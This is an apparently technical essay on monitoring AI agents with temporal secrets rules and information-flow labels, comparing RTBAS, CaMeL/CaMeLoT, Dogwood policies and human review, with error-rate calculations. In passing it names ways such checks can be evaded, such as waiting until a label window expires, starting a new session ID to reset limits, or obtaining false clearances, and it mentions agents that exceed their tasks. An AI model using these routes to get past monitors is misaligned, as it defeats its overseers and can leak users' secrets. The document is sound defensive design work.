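Different denials count as mistakes under the "once" rule and under information-flow control. When an agent has read a real password, the "once" rule correctly denies even an email about lunch. Information-flow control is meant to track where the data goes, and the password never went into that email, so under this approach the same denial is an error even though every label is right.

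Creep and false labels can both block harmless actions in the same system. Suppose 30% of sessions read a real secret, and every session ends with one harmless email. With a perfect labeler, the monitor denies 30% of those emails because of creep. If each harmless event has a p = 1% chance of a false label, and each of the other sessions has 100 such events, false labels block another 44.4% of the emails, for a total of 74.4%.

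### Keeping only the labels that matter

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed to pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. The later work on agents described below builds on or resembles this idea. With two levels, their method works as follows:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The system calculates how probable the same answer would be if the model had only the public documents.
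3. If the answer fits almost as well, within a tolerance called λ, the model answers again from the public documents alone, and the new answer gets the label "public".

The method is safe because step 3 generates a new answer. If the system wrongly decides that a secret document didn't matter, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document. This depends on the document having the right label, and Siddiqui and colleagues assume that all input labels are correct.

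The tests used Llama 2 models, with "low integrity" as the label for unreliable sources and "high integrity" for reliable ones. On 3,465 questions about news articles, the conservative rule gave a stricter label than necessary in 647 cases, or 18.7%. With the smaller model, the method corrected 56.7% of those. In 40 hand-written agent conversations, the conservative label was too strict in 20 by design. The method corrected 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used corrected 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

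The results depended heavily on λ, and the best setting differed between datasets. A low tolerance keeps labels that the answer doesn't need, while a high tolerance drops documents the answer needs. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that an attacker could add distracting, unreliable text to keep the label strict and make the system less useful. A fake key planted in a README could have a similar effect under a "once" rule.

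Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied selective labels to agents that call tools in *RTBAS*. They object that the earlier method can need 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six security levels, and that it doesn't cover what happens after the model's response. The first objection matters little for a simple secrets rule, since two levels leave only one smaller context to test. The second matters more, because an agent's output leads to a tool call, whose result becomes part of the context for the next call.

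RTBAS divides the session's history into regions, each with a security label, and handles the agent's next step like this:

1. A screener picks the regions that the next step needs.
2. The system combines the labels of those regions and takes the strictest.
3. It hides any region with a stricter label than that.
4. The agent proposes a tool call from the remaining text.
5. If the combined label is too strict for that tool, the system asks the user for confirmation.
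6. The tool's result carries the combined label along with any label of its own.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and names the relevant regions. The other uses attention scores from a small open model to estimate how strongly each region affected the output. It reached 81% accuracy on test data. The user gets unnecessary questions if a screener picks too many regions, and the agent lacks information it needs if the screener picks too few. Neither mistake leaks data as long as the regions' own labels are right.

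### What screening did to tasks and confirmations

Zhong and colleagues first tested RTBAS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. In each of its 629 attack cases, a tool's output contains a prompt injection. The test had no user to confirm tool calls, so RTBAS skipped any call that needed confirmation.

Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Most of the drop was in the Slack tasks, where completion fell to 22% and 33%, respectively. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it, which Zhong and colleagues consider unsafe without a user's approval. These losses came from refusing to act on text correctly labeled untrusted, rather than from false labels.

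Under attack, RTBAS's task completion was less than 1% lower than an undefended agent's when it used the language model screener and 3% lower when it used the attention screener. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. One attack did not break the policy because it appeared in text the user had written, which was labeled "high integrity". This was in effect a missed label, which the screener could not correct.

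For private data, they wrote 37 test cases about payments, flight bookings and shopping. People marked the private data in advance and decided which tool calls should need confirmation. The published rates are all multiples of 1/37, so the next table shows them as numbers of cases.

| Setup | Unnecessary confirmation | Needed confirmation missing | Tasks completed if the user refuses every request | Tasks completed if the user approves every request |
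|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 | 19 | 35% | 35% |
| Always ask | 11 | 0 | 0% | 83% or 91% |
| RTBAS, language model screener | 3 | 4 | 40% | 83% |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 | 4 | 43% | 75% |

The paper's discussion uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite sense to its formal definitions, and the table follows the discussion. The paper also gives two figures for the setup that always asks, with a user who approves everything.

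The "always ask" row is the closest measurement of a "once" rule. Zhong and colleagues describe this setup as treating a tool call as private whenever any private data is in the context. It therefore behaves like a "once" rule, except that it asks the user instead of denying the call. It asked unnecessarily in 11 of 37 cases (29.7%), and screening reduced that to 3 or 6.

But the 29.7% can't be used to estimate the rate in real sessions. By design, the agent encounters private data even in the benchmark tasks that could succeed without it, so the number of unnecessary questions depends on how many such tasks the benchmark includes. The labels were also correct, so all 11 cases are creep, not false blocks.

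Screening was less reliable at identifying exactly which categories of private data a call would reveal. The language model screener got the full set right for about 70% of calls. The attention screener was right for about 57%, almost the same as assuming that every call reveals every category. A user who would share a card number but not a passport number could still get a misleading question. Screening also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. In the banking tasks, the language model screener raised the average cost per task from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

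### Blocking a safe plan before it runs

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also limits label creep by tracking where each variable in a program came from, so a message inherits only the labels of the variables that went into it. A planning model writes this short program from the user's request, and a separate model without tools reads untrusted text for it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program against temporal rules before any tool runs.

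At that point nobody knows what the tools will return, so CaMeLoT has to label data cautiously. A calendar entry's description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it. The plan doesn't show who wrote it, so CaMeLoT marks the description, and everything computed from it, as *tainted*, meaning possibly untrustworthy.

Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeLoT may also block some safe plans that contain loops, because it checks each plan as if a loop could run any number of times, including none. For example, a plan may request approval inside a loop over a list of alerts and then disconnect a computer from the network. Even if the list always contains an alert, CaMeLoT rejects the plan because there would be no approval if the loop never ran.

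On 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, CaMeLoT and CaMeL both let 42 plans through successfully and both blocked 17. Both also let through 22 plans that didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT alone passed nine plans, and CaMeL alone passed seven.

Those seven are the most likely cases of over-blocking, since CaMeL allowed them once it had access to the real data. They make up 14.3% of the 49 plans that succeeded under CaMeL. Six of the seven were office tasks, where CaMeLoT could only partly determine the output's origin for 13 of 14 information-gathering tools. This suggests that missing information caused most of the extra blocks, although the published totals don't include a reason for each block.

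### Does a false alarm stay cheap once the agent is running?

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that rejecting an unsafe plan before execution saves model calls and tool calls and leaves nothing to undo. CaMeLoT can also send the planning model the path through the plan that broke the rule, so that the model can revise the plan. The same reasoning applies when CaMeLoT rejects a safe plan by mistake. At worst, the user waits through more planning and gets no result. The comparison with CaMeL leaves it unclear how often revision would get a wrongly rejected plan accepted, because the researchers mostly switched off this step.

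None of these savings applies to a running session. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigates a security alert and then needs approval to disconnect a computer. If the approval is missing, a monitor that checks each call detects this only after the agent has finished the investigation.

A "once" rule also makes repair harder. A planner can move a send ahead of a file read, or leave out the read. In the README trace, it could have the agent run the tests and post the results before opening the README. By the time a monitor denies the post at event 4, it is too late to reorder the steps because the agent has already opened the README.

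An agent blocked by a false label can start again in a new session, but longer tasks need more restarts. Suppose a task takes 40 judged actions followed by one send, the false-label probability p is 1% per action, and the errors are independent. A session reaches the end without a false label with probability 0.99^40, or 66.9%, so the agent needs 1.49 attempts on average, or about 60 actions. For a task of 100 actions, it needs 2.73 attempts, or about 273 actions. If the false label comes from a README that the labeler misjudges every time, restarting doesn't help.

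An agent blocked partway through a task can also leave things worse than if it had never started. For example, it may open an incident ticket and take an employee's computer offline before a false `secret_read` label stops it from notifying the outside team that handles such incidents. The computer stays offline and the ticket stays open. A checker that rejected the plan at the start would have kept the computer online but left the alert unhandled.

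Checking the plan in advance can't replace checking at run time, because the README's text isn't available until the agent opens it. A checker that looks only at the plan never sees the keys, so it can't mistake a sample key for a real one or recognise a real key. It would have to assume that every file that might hold a secret does, and so reject any plan that reads such a file and later sends something outside.

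## How can the rule be rewritten so that a false label does not last?

A developer who wants to keep checking calls at run time can change the rule instead of the labeler. Some rewrites stop counting old labels, and others require more evidence before the monitor blocks anything. Nothing in a label shows whether it is false, so each rewrite also allows some sends that the original secrets rule would deny. Those sends count as false allows here, even if the rewritten rule permits them.

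The table shows the chance that the monitor wrongly denies a send right after event n in a session without real secrets, if p = 1% and errors are independent.

| The monitor denies a send if | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| there has ever been a `secret_read` label ("once") | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| there was one in the last 20 events | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| there was one and nothing has cleared it since, with clearances at 10% of events | 9.2% | 9.2% |
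| there have been two | 26.4% | over 99.9% |
| there have been three | 7.9% | 99.7% |
| two independent labelers have marked the same event | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| a labeler judges that the message itself comes from a secret | 1% | 1% |

The window, the reset and the check on the message each keep the risk constant however long the session runs. Under the other rewrites, the risk starts lower but still grows with every event.

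### A window of recent events

The simplest change is an age limit on labels:

> `send_external` implies no `secret_read` in the last w events

The rewritten rule denies a send if any of the last w events, including the current one, was labeled `secret_read`. To apply it, the monitor keeps a countdown instead of a bit. A `secret_read` label sets the countdown to w, each event without one lowers it by 1 until it reaches 0, and the monitor denies sends while it is above 0. Only w labels can affect any one decision, so the risk of a false block levels off at 1-(1-p)^w, where p is the chance that an event gets a false label. At p = 1%, the risk is 4.9% for a window of 5 events, 18.2% for 20 and 39.5% for 50.

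In the README trace, a window of 5 keeps the false label from event 2 in force through event 6. The monitor still denies the test results at event 4, but it allows the fix at event 7 and the email at event 10.

A window shortens false blocks but does not make them rarer. If an agent sends after each of 100 harmless events, a window of 20 lowers the share of denied sends from 37.2% to 16.5%. But 63.4% of sessions still have at least one false block, because every false label blocks the send right after it.

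A real secret read also stops counting after w events. If the agent reads a password at event 1 and tries to send after each of 100 events, the "once" rule denies all 100 sends, while a window of 20 allows 80 of them. An attacker who controls the agent only has to make it wait until the window has passed.

A window can also be set in clock time, and the risk then depends on how fast the agent works. The agent in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* took about 4.5 actions a minute. At that pace, a five-minute window holds about 22 labels and the risk is 19.8%, while a one-hour window holds about 267 labels and the risk is 93.2%.

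A slow step has the opposite effect. AWS mentions coding agents that start a build and then wait twenty minutes for it. If such an agent reads a password just before the build, a five-minute window expires before the build finishes, so the agent can send the password in its next step.

### A reset

Under a reset, a label counts until something clears it:

> `send_external` implies not (`not_cleared` S `secret_read`)

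The monitor denies a send if there has been a `secret_read` label and no clearance since. A clearance might be a person confirming that the file was harmless, or the model restarting with an empty context and no leftover files that could contain the secret.

Suppose each event has a chance r of being a genuine clearance. The bit is wrongly 1 after an event if that event gets a false label, or if the bit was already 1 and the event brings neither a false label nor a clearance. In a long session, the chance x that the bit is 1 stops changing, so:

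> x = p + (1-p)(1-r)x, which gives x = p/(p+r-pr)

At p = 1% and r = 10%, x is 9.2%. The risk approaches that level quickly and is 8.3% after 20 events. If r is 0, the formula gives 100%, which is the risk under the "once" rule in a long enough session.

Asking a person for a clearance every ten events is demanding. At r = 1%, the risk settles at 50.3%. It makes more sense to ask for a clearance only when the monitor is about to deny a send. In the README trace, the user would get one question at event 4, and the sends at events 7 and 10 would go through without further questions.

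The danger is that a false clearance reopens sending after a real secret read. If the labeler has a chance c of wrongly marking each event as a clearance, the chance that sending has reopened d events after the read is 1-(1-c)^d, ignoring false `secret_read` labels. At c = 1% and d = 100 that is 63.4%, the same as the risk of a false block under "once". So a language model that judges whether the situation now looks safe is a poor source of clearances. A button that only a person can press is much better, although people make mistakes too.

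A clearance can also cover too much. Suppose an agent reads `.env`, which contains a real password, and later reads a README with a sample key. The user checks the README, sees that the key is fake and clears the bit. If the monitor stores only one bit, this also clears the label for the real password. The monitor therefore has to store which event each label belongs to and clear only the label for the event the user checked.

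Resets also help with the approval rule, where a false `approved` would otherwise permit every later deletion. The developer can make each approval good for one use. An example in AWS's guide to Dogwood permits a money transfer only if an approval completed within the last hour and no transfer has completed since. With a similar rule for deletions, a false `approved` permits one deletion instead of ten.

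However, the example counts only completed transfers, so it can miss calls that an agent makes at the same time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes the same problem in a spending limit. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has completed, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three despite a $5,000 cap. Two simultaneous deletions could share one approval in the same way.

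### Two or three labels instead of one

The monitor can also wait for more than one label:

> `send_external` implies fewer than k `secret_read` labels so far

In 100 harmless events at p = 1%, the probability of no false label is 36.6% and the probability of exactly one is 37.0%. That leaves a 26.4% probability of two or more, which is the risk for k = 2. Subtracting the 18.5% probability of exactly two gives 7.9%, the risk for k = 3.

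Requiring more than one label only delays a false block. After 300 events, the risk is 80.2% if the rule needs two labels and 57.8% if it needs three. Counting only labels from the last 20 events keeps the risk low, because two false labels rarely fall that close together. With this window, a rule that needs two labels has a risk of 1.7%.

Requiring more than one count works poorly for secrets, because one real read is enough for a leak but no longer enough for a block. If the agent reads exactly one secret in 100 judged events, with p = q = 1% and k = 2, the monitor still isn't blocking sends at the end of 37.3% of sessions. In almost all of the others, it blocks only because a false label supplied the second count. A count makes more sense for something an attacker has to do repeatedly, such as copying hundreds of customer records one at a time.

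Repeated errors also weaken the protection. If a pattern match mislabels the README every time, an agent that opens it twice has reached k = 2. Counting distinct files would fix that. InfoQ's list of Dogwood operators includes one that counts distinct values, but AWS mentions only plain counts and sums in its documentation for the hosted service.

### A second check on each marked event

Two labels are better evidence if they come from different labelers and concern the same event. If the monitor sets the bit only when both labels are "yes", and the labelers' errors are independent, the false-label rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the risk of setting the bit falsely at least once over 100 events is 1.0%.

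Real labelers make some of the same errors. The risk over 100 events would be 19.6% at a correlation of 0.21 and 43.2% at 0.56, the two correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured.

The pair misses a secret if either labeler does. If each labeler misses 10% of secrets and their errors are independent, the pair misses 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The pair's miss rate is lower if the labelers tend to miss the same secrets. With a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, it would be 14.0%.

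The second labeler only has to check events that the first one marked, which is one in a hundred harmless events at p = 1%. The developer can therefore use a slower and better model, or a person. The check can wait until the agent tries to send, as long as the monitor keeps the text of each marked event and the second labeler examines it before the first denial. In the README trace, the second labeler would read the README's text at event 4 and recognise that the key is a sample, and the monitor would remove the mark and allow all three sends. In a session without sends, the second labeler would never run.

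### Checking the message instead of the session

The secrets rule blocks an email about lunch because it only checks order. A developer can instead ask where the message came from:

> `send_external` implies not `derived_from_secret`

Both atoms now describe the same event, and the rule has no temporal operator. If the labeler for `derived_from_secret` wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, each harmless send has a 1% chance of being blocked, no matter how many events came before it. For the three sends in the README trace, the chance of at least one false block is 3.0%.

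The hard part is labeling the message correctly. One method is to search it for text that looks like a secret. This works for a password copied word for word, but it can miss text that the agent has translated, split across two messages or encoded.

The other method is to track the data. This is fairly reliable for program variables, as in CaMeL, but much less so for text that a language model writes, where RTBAS has to estimate which parts of the context mattered. With tracking, a false label stays on the README but affects only messages based on the README. The test results at event 4 would go out, while a summary that quotes the README might not.

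Without a latch, the chance that a secret gets out grows with each attempt to send it. The "once" rule stops every later send if the labeler catches a single read of the secret, but under the new rule the labeler has to catch every message that contains it. If the labeler has an independent 10% chance of missing each such message and the agent tries ten times, the chance that at least one gets through is 65.1%.

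### "Unknown" persists as well

A labeler that has to answer yes or no will sometimes guess. A third label, "unknown", removes the need to guess, and Ferrando and Malvone's pair of atoms for "known to be true" and "known to be false" allows for one. But it doesn't help with persistence. If "no" is the lowest value and "yes" the highest, "once" becomes:

> new value = the higher of the current label and the old value

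| Old value | Current label | New value |
|---|---|---|
| no | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | no | unknown |
| unknown | yes | yes |
| yes | unknown | yes |

After an "unknown", the value can change to "yes" but never back to "no". This is logically correct, because if nobody knows whether the README contained a secret, later harmless events don't settle whether the agent has ever read a secret.

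If the labeler never gives a false "yes" but answers "unknown" for a share u of harmless events, the chance that the value is "unknown" after n events is 1-(1-u)^n. If every former false "yes" becomes an "unknown", u is 1% and the chance after 100 events is 63.4%. A cautious labeler would probably also answer "unknown" for some events that it used to label correctly, which would raise u. At u = 3%, the chance after 100 events is 95.2%.

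If the monitor denies a send after an "unknown", nothing has improved, and if it allows the send, unrecognised secrets get out. The usual compromise is to ask a person, but then the user is asked again at every later send. With u = 1% and a send after each of 100 events, the user would get 37.2 questions per session on average. In the README trace, there would be three, at events 4, 7 and 10, all because of the same sample key.

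The questions stop only if the monitor shows the user the README and stores the answer as a new label for event 2. The label "unknown" is then useful because it separates doubtful events worth asking about from clear ones. But the stored answer clears the event, so a wrong answer lets the agent send again.

### Windows and sessions in Dogwood

Amazon offers several of these rewrites in Dogwood, the policy language of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. Each tool call passes through a gateway outside the agent's code, where a policy engine allows or denies it.

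The operator `formerly within` is "once" with a clock-time window. A secrets rule would forbid a tool that sends data outside if a tool that reads secrets completed within, say, the last hour. Developers have to state a window, which can be at most 24 hours. At 4.5 actions a minute, an agent takes about 6,400 actions in that time, so choosing the maximum gives hardly any relief from false labels.

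A rule can use `since within` to express a reset and `count` to express a threshold. AWS limits each policy to three temporal operators and each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, so a developer may have to split up a rule that combines many tools and exceptions. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions. A developer who adds a window and a reset therefore can't use those tools to check the new rule for mistakes.

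Each session's history starts empty, and the caller chooses the session ID. A request without an ID fails if the engine has a temporal policy. AWS warns that a caller who controls the ID can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. Likewise, an application that gave each message its own session ID would never trigger a secrets rule.

A safe reset needs both a new session ID and a new context, because changing the ID doesn't clear the model's context. If the application starts a new session to remove a false label but passes the old conversation to the model, any real secret in that conversation will be in the new session without its label.

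AgentCore also has a log-only mode, in which the policy engine makes every decision but the gateway doesn't enforce it. AWS lets developers use this mode for a whole engine or a single policy. It is a good way to count false blocks before they affect anyone, provided developers count sessions rather than denials. In log-only mode, the README trace would produce three logged denials with a single cause.

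The log may also differ from what enforcement would produce. A call that the engine would have denied runs anyway, so the agent gets a result and has no reason to look for a workaround. The first would-be denial in each session is therefore more informative than the later ones.

### Can a content check feed a temporal condition?

The Dogwood rules so far depend on which tool ran and what it returned, so their labels are nearly exact. AgentCore can also check the meaning of text. *AWS's Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces checks for harmful content, prompt injection and sensitive information in the inputs of every call and the outputs of authorized calls.

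Each check returns a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the policy compares it with a threshold. The default thresholds are 0.2 for harmful content and sensitive information and 0.4 for prompt attacks (Jinno, 2026, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies to block...*). In one of Jinno's tests, a check blocked the same threatening Japanese sentence three times out of four, probably because the score varied around 0.2. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that identical text can get different labels.

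AgentCore doesn't directly let a score like that set the bit for `formerly within`. If it did, one score slightly above 0.2 would block sends for the whole window. AWS lists the fields that a temporal condition can match for each past event, such as the tool's inputs and outputs and who made the request, and none of them is a content score. One policy can contain both a content check and a temporal condition, but the engine evaluates them independently. In AWS's example, the content check looks for account numbers in the current request, while the temporal condition adds up earlier transfers.

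A content check can still affect later decisions indirectly. When the engine denies a call, it records an `error` event, which a temporal condition can match. AWS shows a policy that forbids transfers for three minutes after a denied balance request. If a content check denied the balance request by mistake, transfers would also be blocked for three minutes.

This route makes labels less accurate because the engine also records an `error` event when a tool fails, so a timeout looks the same as a denial. Suppose the content check wrongly denies 1% of calls to a tool and another 2% of the remaining calls fail for ordinary reasons. Within 100 calls, the chance of at least one `error` event is 95.1%, compared with 63.4% for the content check alone.

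Mistakes in a policy can cause further errors. When Jinno wrote one content policy for two targets, the gateway denied every normal request to one of them and returned a message that it couldn't evaluate the check. In effect, AgentCore treated "unknown" as "deny". A temporal condition that matched those denials would have blocked other tools too.

The other indirect route is through a tool's own output. One AWS example permits a sale of shares only if an earlier approval returned `approved: true`. A developer could write a file-reading tool that runs a classifier on each file and returns `contains_secret: true` or `false`, then forbid sends for 24 hours after a `true`. AWS doesn't give this example, but its list of fields allows it. The policy engine would treat the classifier's answer as fact, so with p = 1% and 100 files read within the window, the risk of a false block would again be 63.4%.

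For many agents, it would be better to apply the content check to the read itself. AgentCore can withhold a tool's output after the call if a check finds sensitive information in it. The agent then never sees the secret and can't leak it, so the rule doesn't have to restrict later sends. In the README trace, a false label would keep the agent from seeing the README, but all three messages would go out. This doesn't work for an agent that needs the secret for its task, such as one that logs in to a database with a password from a settings file.

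## Should the block stay permanent when labels can be wrong?

Every rewrite of the secrets rule allows some sends after a real secret read. The original "once" rule allows none if the labeler catches the read, and there are good reasons to keep the block permanent.

### Why the block should never expire

Waiting doesn't remove information from an agent's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the program adds every tool result to the conversation history and passes that history to the model at each step. A password from event 2 is therefore still in the model's input at event 90. If the agent summarizes old messages to save space, the password may survive in the summary or in a file.

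Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove a version of this for their system, which tracks who may see the data in an agent's context. Reading more data can never widen that group. If a rule blocks a call because of an earlier event, as the secrets rule does, only an authority outside the agent can grant an exception.

A false block is also easier to repair than a leak. A person can read the blocked message and send it by hand. After a leak, a company can replace a password but can't take back customer records. Anthropic treats leaks as hard to undo in Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

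A rule without exceptions is also easy to audit, since the auditor only has to look for a send after a `secret_read` label. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* makes a similar claim about labels that follow data through a session, saying that people can audit the checks because they don't depend on a model's judgment. But many of Microsoft's labels come from facts such as whether a code repository is public or private, not from a classifier that can be wrong.

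### How often is a block justified?

These arguments matter only if the agent has really read a secret. Suppose 0.1% of events are real secret reads, p is 1%, q is 10%, a session has 100 judged events, and everything is independent. The share of justified blocks then follows in four steps:

1. An event gets a `secret_read` label if it is a real read that the labeler catches (0.1% × 90% = 0.090%) or a harmless event that it mislabels (99.9% × 1% = 0.999%). Together that is 1.089%.
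2. The bit is 1 at the end of the session unless all 100 events go unlabeled, so its probability is 1 - 0.98911^100, or 66.5%.
3. The agent reads no secret in 0.999^100, or 90.5%, of sessions. The labeler wrongly sets the bit in 63.4% of those, which is 57.4% of all sessions.
4. Dividing 57.4% by 66.5% gives 86.2%.

When the monitor blocks a send at the end of a session, there is an 86.2% chance that the agent has read no secret. The labeler correctly labels 99% of harmless events, but actual reads of secrets are so rare that false labels outnumber true ones by 11 to 1.

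Even the remaining 13.8% includes some luck, because a false label may have set the bit instead of the real read. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in monitors for coding agents. One monitor with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the sessions in which the agent went beyond its task in a harmful way. But more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

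### When is blocking still the cheaper choice?

A block that is usually wrong can still be worth having. Suppose the agent tries to send one message at the end of the session, the bit is 1, and any message sent after a real read would leak the secret. Blocking is cheaper if:

> 13.8% × cost of a leak > 86.2% × cost of a wrongly denied send

That holds if a leak is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a wrongly denied send. Leaking a customer database is clearly that much worse than delaying an email.

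The next table shows how the threshold changes with p and the share of events that are real reads. As before, q is 10% and n is 100.

| Share of real reads | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10.4 | 65.5 | 99.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

If real reads are ten times rarer, the threshold is roughly ten times higher. Raising p has less and less effect, because at p = 5% the bit is already 1 in almost every session and is very weak evidence of a secret. The threshold of 9.5 is then the ratio of sessions without a secret to sessions with one.

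Anthropic reports that the classifier in auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With those rates as p and q, the threshold would be 3.5. The rates give only a rough idea of what a good classifier can do here, because this one judges actions, and recognising a secret in a file may be easier or harder.

The figure of 6.2 is probably too low, for two reasons:

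- Most messages after a real read don't contain the secret. If one in ten does, the threshold rises to about 71. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), the information-flow system of Costa and colleagues flagged 94 of 140 test cases in which the tracked data never reached the outgoing call, an example of label creep.
- A permanent block denies every later send. If ten sends follow and the first leak would do all the damage, a wrong block costs ten denials and the threshold is 62.

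A denial also does more harm when nobody is there to respond. A developer at the keyboard can send the message in a minute, but an agent running overnight may lose the whole night's work.

### What people do when they see too many prompts

Handing a blocked send to a person helps only if that person reviews it carefully. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products. Fifteen ask users to approve actions while the agent runs, but none lets them label data as trusted or secret, so in practice people approve actions and have no label to correct.

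In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts with its classifier, so careful developers may well do better.

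A similar decline appears over months in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The agents' code may have improved over that time, which the researchers couldn't measure directly, but approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a developer shouldn't treat them as a preference.

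Other users switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports involve automatic approval, which users accept to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Parallax* (2026) predicts that false blocks will also lead users to switch checks off, as happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. None of this evidence is about blocks that last a whole session, but users are unlikely to be more patient with those.

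A strict rule can protect less than a milder one if users switch it off. In the example above, about 3 leaks per 1,000 sessions get through when nobody can switch off the permanent block, and 26 get through when a quarter of sessions run without it. Users can also clear the bit without a special setting by starting a new session.

### Reviewing the label is not the same as approving the send

In the README trace, the monitor could ask the user either "May the agent post these test results?" or "Is the key in this README real?" The user has to answer the first question again at every send, and the test results don't help them answer it. They only have to answer the second question once, and can do so by looking at the file.

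*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference to reduce the number of questions the user has to answer. In its example, an agent has to carry out ten tasks from an email that may or may not be trustworthy. Vouching for the email takes the user one decision, while approving each action takes ten.

However, they deliberately don't let users release secret data in the same way, because whether private information may go out depends on the situation. This is a good objection to clearing a true label, but it doesn't apply to a false one. Removing the label from a sample key releases nothing secret. A review should therefore have two possible outcomes:

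- If the label is false, the person removes it. If no other label remains, all later sends can go through.
- If the label is true, it stays. The person may still approve a particular message, but the approval covers only that message.

Kravchenko and colleagues' system handles exceptions in the second way. A ruling by a person or another authority permits one exact call and leaves the labels and the history unchanged. The log links every exception to its ruling, so an audit is still possible, though exceptions make it take longer.

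Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. A *high-water mark* is a label that rises to the level of the most secret data a program has read and never falls, much like the bit for "once". *Declassification* means deliberately lowering such a label under stated conditions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without safe, automatic ways to lower labels, agents may become unusable.

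One such condition, robust declassification, is that an attacker must not be able to trigger the release. In a sample policy from Microsoft, an agent can send a message to people who weren't cleared to read it, but a person must approve it first if untrusted data influenced the call. The approval prompt lists who would newly see the content. By the same principle, the agent must not be able to clear its own labels or write the explanation that a label reviewer reads.

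Kravchenko and colleagues also adapt an older technique that avoids raising the label. The agent opens a doubtful file in a separate branch, which can return only something like a number or a choice from a fixed list. If that answer is safe under the policy, the main agent's label doesn't change. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of simulated office tasks when it had every way of recovering from a denial. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35.0% when the system no longer suggested how to recover.

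Reviewers seem to decide better when they can see the earlier events. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. The volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action, and 24.2% when the screen also showed the user's original restriction and linked the action to the events behind it. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. With a plain log in time order, the volunteers did nearly as well, approving 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the study was too small to show that linking the events made a difference.

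Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, which should keep people alert. In the example here, a reviewer would see 11 false labels for every true one and might soon start clicking through them without checking. An automated check could remove some of the false ones first. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a second check of flagged calls released 9 of 41 harmless ones and none of 242 harmful ones. That looks safe, but a person would still have to review most of the flagged calls.

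### Permanent block, review and expiry compared

The next table applies the policies to 1,000 sessions with the same rates as before, of which 95 include a real secret read. Each session ends with one send, and any send after a real read leaks the secret. The reviewer checks every label, about 1,089, and recognises all the false ones. The last column uses assumed weights of 1 for a wrongly denied send, 20 for a leak and 0.1 for each label checked.

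| Policy | Harmless sends denied | Leaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 95 | 1,904 |
| Permanent block | 574 | 3 | 641 |
| Labels expire after 20 events | 165 | 63 | 1,431 |
| Review, all true labels kept | 0 | 9 | 291 |
| Review, 90% of true labels kept | 0 | 17 | 456 |
| Review, 13.6% of true labels kept | 0 | 83 | 1,770 |

Expiry does badly because most real reads happen more than 20 events before the send, and the secret is still in the agent's context. It is better than both a permanent block and no rule only if a leak is between 5.2 and 6.8 times as bad as a wrongly denied send. Expiry makes more sense for data that goes stale, such as a login code valid for five minutes.

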